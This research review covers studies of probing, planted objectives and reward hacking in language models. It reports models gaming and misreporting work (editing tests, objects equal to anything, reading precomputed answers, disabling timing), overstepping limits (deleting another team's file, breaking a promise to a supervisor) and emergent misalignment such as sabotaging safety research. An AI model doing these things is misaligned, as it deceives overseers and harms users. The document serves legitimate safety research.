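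One remedy would be to take the sign from the model's behaviour, for example by checking whether fine-tuning made "great" more or less probable after "That movie was". Marks and colleagues ran one test that depends on behaviour. They used GPT-4 to pick out autoencoder features related to the training task, then set those features to zero and measured the reward of the text the models wrote. The reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m, and stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. This is some evidence that the features matter in the two Pythia models, though zeroing an equal number of random features would have been a useful comparison.

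### Information that a network holds but does not use

Even with correct labels, a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a layer in which one part describes the world accurately, but the rest of the network uses only another part.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started with random ones instead, the probes'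 accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

The word-sentiment experiment has the same problem. A language model may already distinguish "great" from "awful" before fine-tuning on the reward, so a probe on the fine-tuned model may be detecting something the model learned in pretraining. Running the same probe on the original model would help to separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in fine-tuning.

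Whether a probe can read information from an activation doesn't always show whether the model uses that activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects and reports that replacing some middle-layer activations changes the model's answer, even though probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes can recover the count from activations for the same objects, but those activations no longer affect the answer.

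### What a probe's accuracy should be compared with

The simplest control is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If 90% of the examples are positive, a probe that has learned nothing can be right 90% of the time.

A probe can also score well by memorizing the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by assigning each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When the real task was to identify parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a more flexible one 97.3%. On the random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 percentage points. The more flexible probe's accuracy is much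 weaker evidence about the network, because that probe could have learned almost any labels.

Shuffled labels can rule out a more specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to success on the task. Copying states from early in the chain succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they must have detected something besides position.

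None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases the information a probe relies on, and reports that a probe can be highly accurate even when the model doesn't use that information for its main task.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that match a truth probe with those that affect a model's answers. They instructed a language model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its activations into autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the direction the probe reads, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped between 13% and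 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The difference was smaller when the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The flips didn't make the model more truthful. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. An intervention can therefore show that a feature affects behaviour without showing that the probe's label describes what the feature does.

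### Testing whether reward teaches the state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) combines several of these controls in tasks where the right answer is known at every step. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees all the symbols but not the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the final number of 1s is even.

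Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate. If V(q, r) is the chance of success from state q with r steps left, and p is the chance that the agent controls a step, then

V(q, r) = p · max V(q′, r − 1) + (1 − p) · average V(q′, r − 1),

where q′ is the state that follows q, and the maximum and average are over the possible symbols. For parity, the best rate is 75%. Half the time the agent chooses the last symbol and can make the count even, and otherwise it succeeds half the time by luck. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum.

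A linear probe then tries to read the state from the agent's activations. Its *recovery* is

(acc − maj) / (1 − maj),

where acc is its accuracy on new episodes and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If one state occurs 60% of the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, recovery is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Allchin also trains the same kind of network to predict the state directly. If it succeeds, a low recovery in the agent can't be due to a network too limited to represent the state.

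Much depends on whether symbols ever merge states, meaning that they send two different states to the same one. In parity, each symbol sends "even" and "odd" to different states, so the agent has to keep a running count. In a task where only the last symbol matters, each new symbol makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Allchin calls machines that never merge states *permutation automata* and suggests why they are hard to learn from a reward at the end. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about the agent's earlier choice unless the agent reacts to that symbol.

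Of 153 randomly generated automata, 103 were permutation automata. A linear probe's average recovery of the state was below 0.5 for agents trained on 86 of these and on 20 of the other 50. A more flexible probe also failed on 103 of these 106 automata, so the linear probe was probably not the cause. Most of these agents also earned little reward. Agents reached 85% of the optimum without learning the state on only 2 of the 106 automata, so successful shortcuts were rare in these tasks.

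Other agents had the information and still performed badly. When the task was to end on the sequence 1000, the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above the majority baseline, but the agent earned only 41% of the optimal reward. On a barcode checksum, the agent also earned little, but the probe was only 3 points above the baseline. Reward alone would not reveal this difference between the two agents.

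To test whether agents used the state, Allchin changed their activations along the direction that the probe had found. On a similar task, ending on 101, this changed the action as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes of the same size. In two runs, changes along the probe's direction worked no better than random ones, although the probe could read the state. Agents trained on the same task with the same method can therefore differ in whether they use a state that a probe can read.

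Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 language models. In one counting task, a probe could read the state with 87% accuracy before any training on the task, compared with 14% for guessing. Probe results on pretrained models should therefore often be compared with results from the same model before training on the task, rather than with chance. In one later run, a probe could still read the state with 78% accuracy after the model's reward had collapsed to 6% of the optimum.

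Decoding information from an agent's activations doesn't show what the agent's goal is. An agent rewarded for even counts and an agent rewarded for odd counts need the same information, so a parity probe could be equally accurate on both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at how each agent uses that information.

### Planting an objective to check the method

If researchers train a model to have a particular objective, they know what a correct reading of its activations should show. For example, they could train one language model on the VADER ratings and another on the same ratings with their signs reversed. A method that gives the same result for both models cannot be measuring which words each model learned to favour.

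*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether auditors could find a planted objective without being told what it was. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the objective was to please reward models, and teams of auditors identified it using tools that included sparse autoencoders. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe provides, because the auditors had to discover the objective and the organizers could check their answer. But the test does not show whether the same tools would find an objective that nobody had planted.

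The way researchers train a behaviour into a model affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

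The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into a standard stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. Mixing it in is probably closer to how an unintended goal would arise, so success with objectives added at the end of training may overstate how well these tools would work on natural ones. All of these models had only about a billion parameters, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to those that develop naturally.

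Planting a behaviour can also change the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the altered model has kept its general abilities, since a damaged model is poor evidence of how capable models work. According to the paper, the hidden-objectives experiment reported how often the model showed the planted behaviour, but not how well it kept its knowledge and conversational ability or whether its activations still looked natural.

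## Coding with exploitable tests: behaviour, answers and activations in one training run

Most of the probing experiments examined models after training, but Beigi and colleagues followed a coding model while it learned to cheat. They compared what it did with what it could explain and what its activations contained.

The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. It saw only the text of each problem. Its reward was the share of tests its solution passed from an incomplete set, and the complete set supplied the gold reward. The test harness that ran each solution on the incomplete set and checked its output also had three known weak points that let a solution pass without solving the problem.

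### Where a poor solution becomes a hack

Both rewards range from 0 to 1, so Beigi and colleagues needed cut-offs to sort the solutions:

| Category | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-honest | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| Narrow-honest | at least 0.8 | between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | at least 0.8 | below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | below 0.8 | any |

If a program passes the incomplete tests, it counts as a hack when it passes 9% of the complete ones and as narrow-honest when it passes 11%. These categories depend only on scores, although their names suggest something about how the program works. A program that exploits a weak point in the tests can therefore count as narrow-honest if it also passes enough of the complete tests, and a sincere attempt can count as a hack if it happens to pass the incomplete tests but few of the complete ones.

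The arithmetic puzzles in *Countdown-Code* avoid this problem, because an expression either equals the target or doesn't. For ordinary programs, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as a hack only if it passes a lenient evaluator, fails a strict one and contains a known trick. This stricter label is less likely to count honest mistakes as hacks, but it misses any trick that isn't on the researchers' list.

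The model's proxy pass rate rose to 86% by the end of the run. Its gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the hack rate approached 65%. If the pass rates also use the 0.8 cut-off, and nearly every program that passes the complete tests also passes the incomplete ones, about 9% of the final solutions were narrow-honest. Counting them all as hacks would then raise the final hack rate only from 65% to 74%.

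The cut-off could matter more for when hacking began. Beigi and colleagues count hacking as sustained once the hack rate reaches 0.25 in two evaluations in a row, which happened near step 164. Narrow-honest solutions had become more common before that. With a higher cut-off, some of them would have counted as hacks, and the measured start would have been earlier. Their main claim is that the model could reason about exploits well before it regularly used them, and an earlier start would shrink that gap.

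### Three abilities, each measured in three ways

The researchers looked for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. They call the combination PRIME, and they measured each part in three ways:

- **Judged reasoning.** Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning that the coding model wrote before each solution. They scored it from 0 to 5 for evidence of each ability.
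- **Direct questions.** The coding model received a problem with a finished solution and answered one question about each ability. The same two judges scored its answers. The problems and solutions stayed the same throughout training, so any change in the answers came from the model.
- **Activation directions.** The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each direct question, just before it answered. For each ability, they averaged the activations that preceded high-scoring answers (4 or 5) and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones (0 or 1). They did this once, at step 200, and then measured how far the activations from other steps pointed in the resulting direction.

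About a third of the exploit explanations that direct questions elicited were missing from the model's written reasoning. This doesn't show that the model was hiding them, because the direct question suggests that a limited evaluator might accept a wrong solution and asks whether there is a concrete way this could happen with the solution shown. The model isn't asked this while it is solving a problem.

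The scoring can also give a detailed but wrong verdict on a program full marks for judging correctness, because the judges reward clear and specific answers and are told not to use test results. By this measure, the model became able to judge correctness near step 27. But at step 40, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged only 11% as wrong. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. The early rise in the score probably means the model had begun giving more definite verdicts. Its verdicts on hacks became accurate much later.

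The two judges agreed on 94% of the labels the researchers audited, and human annotators agreed with them on 92%. This is good evidence that the judges applied the scoring rules consistently, but it doesn't show whether the answers they scored were true.

### What came before the hacking

On both the direct questions and the activations, the abilities appeared in the same order:

| Ability | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers |
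|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began about 60 steps after the model could explain exploits. The hack rate comes from running programs, without any judges, so the two timings rest on separate kinds of evidence.

The agreement between answers and activations is weaker evidence, because the two measurements aren't independent. The labels for the activation directions were judges' scores of the model's own answers, and the activations were recorded just before the model gave those answers. The directions should therefore predict the answers, and on new examples they did. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, they ranked the pair correctly 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the ability, compared with near chance when the labels were shuffled. The directions evidently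 detect something about the coming answer, but they cannot confirm that the answer reflects real knowledge. Their lead of four to seven steps over the answers is therefore little extra evidence that knowledge came before hacking.

It is also unclear how much of this knowledge was new. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on coding problems and let them rewrite the tests. They used pairs of everyday sentences to extract activation directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness", both before and after training. The cosine similarity between the earlier and later directions was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. The models had these general concepts before they learned to hack, and training barely changed how they represented them. However, their activations pointed more strongly along the shortcut direction as the hacking rate rose.

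These concepts are broader than the three abilities, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a score can rise because a model more readily applies knowledge it already had.

### Forecasting the hack rate

To predict hacking, Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's answers to the direct questions scored at least 4 on all three abilities. This combined score reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

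They then took 200 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by current hack rate and combined score. Among those with a hack rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the combined score was low, 18% if it was in the middle and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low combined score reached only 25% over the same interval. The combined score would therefore give useful extra information to a developer who watches only the hack rate.

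However, the combined score may predict hacking partly because it rises during training. Among checkpoints with little hacking, those with higher scores will tend to come from later in the run, so they would be closer to the start of hacking even if the knowledge made no difference. A fairer test would measure whether adding the combined score improves a forecast based on the number of training steps.

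### Changing the reward at step 180

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 0.40 and the combined score about 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. They didn't tell the copies about the change.

Three of the copies trained on harnesses with two of the three weak points repaired, and each switched to exploiting the one that remained. After 60 steps, hacks of that kind made up 49% to 61% of a copy's solutions, depending on which weak point was left. Each copy's explanations of the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using that exploit more often. So the model had not simply memorized one trick, although it already had experience of hacking when the reward changed.

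Another copy trained on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, and the share of robust-honest solutions recovered towards 49%. But its combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the original reward, and hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

It is unsurprising that the knowledge survived, because the gold reward is given for correct programs and doesn't penalise a model for also being able to explain how a wrong program could pass. The result is still a useful warning, because a low hack rate under a good reward didn't mean the model had lost the ability to exploit a bad one.

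The fast return is harder to interpret because 3% of the solutions were still hacks. GRPO can only strengthen hacking if some of the answers it compares are hacks. If 3% of answers are hacks, spread evenly over the problems, about 39% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one. If a new model hacks once in 10,000 answers, only 0.16% of groups do. The remaining hacks could therefore have sped up the return even if the model's ability to explain them had no effect.

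Another result from *Countdown-Code* supports this possibility. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models to imitate 2,000 solutions before reinforcement learning, and varied the share of those solutions that were cheats. The models began to cheat earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%.

A copy that Beigi and colleagues trained on random rewards could help separate the explanations. Its combined score fell to about 0.15, while 4% to 7% of its solutions still met the definition of a hack. If those were real exploits, this copy still hacked more than the gold-trained one but had much less elicited knowledge. Restoring the flawed reward for both copies would show which returned to hacking sooner. Random rewards might also have damaged the model in other ways, so its general coding ability would need checking.

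### Removing the directions

The researchers also tested whether the activation directions affect what the model does. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels. Adding the directions made the model hack more.

Removing them did little harm to the model's general coding ability. Accuracy on problems with no evaluator to exploit fell from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction associated with successful coding lowered it to 0.44, so the test was sensitive enough to detect a larger loss.

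But the model did not replace its hacks with good solutions. Narrow-honest solutions also became rarer, and more programs were ordinary failures, which did not pass even the incomplete tests. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions are involved in how the model adapts its work to an evaluator, but they don't present removing them as a fix without side effects.

This intervention cannot show whether the model had the goal of exploiting the tests or only the ability to, because a model that can no longer work out what the tests will accept will exploit them less often in either case.

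### Knowing an exploit and pursuing it

Someone checking a test harness for security flaws needs to judge whether a program is correct, predict what the tests will accept and explain how a wrong program could pass. A model that did this well would score highly on every direct question but might never hack the tests itself. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities can be used either to find flaws in tests or to exploit them.

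Their comparison of different models shows that knowledge and hacking can come apart:

| Model | Combined score after training | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.48 |

In the Qwen models, both knowledge and hacking increased with size. The Llama model had the highest combined score but hacked much less than the largest Qwen model here. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its earlier safety training reduced its hacking. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to follow instructions writes clearer answers, which the judges reward. In all three model families tested, the instruction-tuned version had a higher combined score than the base version, which fits both explanations.

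*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports more direct evidence from four models trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the models mentioned those methods 25% to 30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. They still rarely cheated unless the prompt encouraged them to. After reinforcement learning on exploitable tests, the two Olmo models cheated reliably, while the two GPT-OSS models never learned to.

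Wu and Tang's experiment suggests that the available rewards also matter. Their models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still included cases that the models' solutions couldn't pass. The models went back to solving the problems, then returned to hacking after about 25 steps with rewrites that worked. On easier problems, one of the two models, Phi-4-mini, got enough reward from solving them and never returned to hacking. A model with reward as its goal would behave this way, but so would a model without that goal if training simply strengthened whatever had worked.

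To test for a goal, researchers can change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with harmless choices of coding style, such as two ways of building a list. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers the first style and users prefer the second, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between how often the two copies use the first style:

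(rate when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

A positive difference means the model follows the grader more than the users. The two need to conflict because a model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want. The researchers also set the grader against the developer's leadership and an invented European law.

They applied this test to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building a list rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about exploits, so memorized tricks can't explain the change. Training to hack apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues note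 that a model could also learn a narrow hacking habit without a general tendency to seek reward.

They found a similar change in early and late checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

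This test comes closer to measuring a goal than asking a model to explain an exploit does, because it shows what the model does when the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's. But a model may follow a grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training, and the test doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. The researchers also needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably, so a small shift in a new model's behaviour could mean either that it doesn't follow graders or that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

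Such a test would be informative for the copy that Beigi and colleagues trained on the gold reward. That training would have stopped a model from hacking whether it had learned to aim for correct solutions or for its grader's approval. The two kinds of model might behave differently if the grader appeared to reward something other than correct solutions.

### Hacking and wider misbehaviour

Beigi and colleagues also asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to coding and measured how often its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways nobody had trained for. The combined score accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints, though some relationship was likely because both rose during training. Beigi and colleagues point out that the combined score began to rise about 45 steps before misalignment did. But it also rose about 40 steps before sustained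 hacking, so misalignment and hacking appeared at roughly the same time. The results would look much the same if hacking itself, rather than the knowledge that came before it, had caused the misalignment.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) had found a link between hacking and wider misbehaviour in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they trained models on coding environments that Anthropic used in production training. Golechha and colleagues write that models that discovered hacks in these environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), this included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The misbehaviour largely stopped when the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, although the models still hacked.

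In replications with open models, Golechha and colleagues found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. In their worst result on a single test, an Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 71% of trials, but it gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of a standard set of questions. Telling models during training that hacking was acceptable had no clear benefit.

Jose and Stastny did find a benefit from telling the model that hacking is acceptable. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, using five runs for each version of the prompt. Models that learned to hack became broadly more misaligned, unless the prompt called hacking acceptable, in which case they ended up about as well-behaved as models that had never learned to hack. The prompts described the hacks in both conditions, so the difference can't come from only one group knowing about them.

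They then tried to produce the same protection with documents instead of a prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Its statements about hacking were therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack would change it.

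## Cheating rates in released models: measuring without the training reward

Beigi and colleagues could compare a model's cheating with its training reward because they chose that reward themselves. Outsiders testing a released model usually can't see what its developers rewarded, but they can give it a task, decide from the instructions what would count as cheating, and count the runs in which it cheats. The model receives no reward for its score on such a test, so the count measures *task gaming*, which means cheating on a task set in the instructions, whatever the cause.

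### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell a cheat from a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They started from two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, where the task is to fix a fault in a real software project. They had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

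- **One-off:** change the expected result of a single test. If the correct value of f(2) is 4, the altered test requires 5.
- **Conflicting:** keep the original test and add one that contradicts it, so that f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

The models under test could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the written description of the task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Because the tests do contradict the description, a program that follows it will fail. A submission can pass only if the program departs from the description or the model has changed the tests, so the cheating rate is the pass rate.

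This reasoning depends on the altered tests being impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the project's known fix and on the unrepaired code. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off versions and 3.4% of conflicting versions that either one passed. They made no such check for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions. A program with an honest mistake might also pass a one-off test by happening to return 5. An ordinary function can't return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so passing a conflicting test is better evidence of a deliberate workaround.

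GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some of its methods were elaborate, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with, or counting the test's calls in order to answer 4 the first time and 5 the second. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly just edited the tests.

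Making the test files read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods of cheating available. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. The near-zero rate is weak evidence that the models had become more honest, because it doesn't count failed attempts to cheat.

### One model, 92% and 1%

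The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

Contradictory instructions can't be the main reason the models cheated. The loosest prompt asked for a program that both followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was arguably obeying half of its instructions. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't mention passing the tests.

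On SWE-bench, the prompt's wording mattered less. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The OpenAI models' rates changed more when Zhong and colleagues let the models end a run by asking for human help. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In many cases, the OpenAI models apparently cheated because they had no accepted way to give up.

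### Finding cheats in ordinary tasks

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so a high score doesn't prove that a model cheated, and someone has to look at what it did. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes doing this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled part of the timing mechanism so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

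METR searched for cheats by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and, separately, by having a language model read the records of runs. People then reviewed the runs that either method flagged. In a comparison on runs from an older Claude model, both methods found the same two cheats, the language model found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods missed cheats independently of each other, the estimated total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a handful of cases, and it is probably low because both methods are likely to miss subtle cheats.

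The measured cheating rate depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the wording of the prompt. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rates may differ because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different supporting software.

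Other researchers have tried to make detection more reliable. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in tasks that also have honest solutions, so that a program can detect when a model uses a loophole. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than impossible tests are, but the program may miss a model that finds a loophole nobody planted.

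A weak detector can badly distort a measured cheating rate. Zhong and colleagues used their known cheats to test language models as monitors. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. At the SWE-bench detection rates, a true cheating rate of 54% would be measured as 23% to 35%, assuming the monitor flagged no honest runs. NIST, the US standards agency, warned that its own counts show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

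### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

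In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or by crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

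| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The deleted file shows how this benchmark differs from an impossible test. The agent was asked to free up space, and it did. Whether the run counts as a cheat depends on a judgment about what the user would have wanted, and another evaluator might call the same run careless. The rates therefore include both behaviour that programmers would recognize as rigging a test and behaviour closer to overstepping one's authority.

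Small differences between models mean little. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so a single run would change a model's rate by 0.8 percentage points. The real totals must be somewhat different, since 4.1% of 125 isn't a whole number. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size could change the order of the best models, but it can't account for the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

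An average cheating rate can hide where a model fails. A score of 4% could mean that the model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter a great deal to a user whose work resembles that scenario.

Other evaluators have tested whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between cheating and capability,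 and that researchers suspect training methods are the cause.

### Did training reward the cheating?

METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in the evaluation, but takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training because cheating earned more reward there. The evaluation tasks presumably resemble the training tasks, so the habit carried over.

This explanation is plausible, because Beigi and colleagues watched a flawed reward produce this kind of behaviour. METR also has some evidence that o3 didn't simply misunderstand its tasks. After the model had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped on the task where METR tried it, and o3 still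 cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research.

But we can know that a model cheats deliberately without knowing where it learned to. In one task, o3 often searched for an answer file that didn't exist. METR wasn't sure this was cheating, but counted it because it looked like something reward hacking in training might have instilled. That decision relied on an assumption about training, so those runs can't be independent evidence that training rewarded cheating.

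A model can learn to cheat in several ways without being rewarded for it. For example, training can increase cheating even if every outcome is labelled correctly. Suppose developers have a model solve problems under a prompt that encourages cheating, discard every solution that cheats, and train the model on the rest without the prompt. The remaining solutions are all correct, but the reasoning behind them may still dwell on the tests and how to get around them, and the model can pick up that habit.

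Training a model on documents about reward hacking can also make it cheat, though the models Golechha and colleagues trained this way rarely cheated unless the prompt encouraged it.

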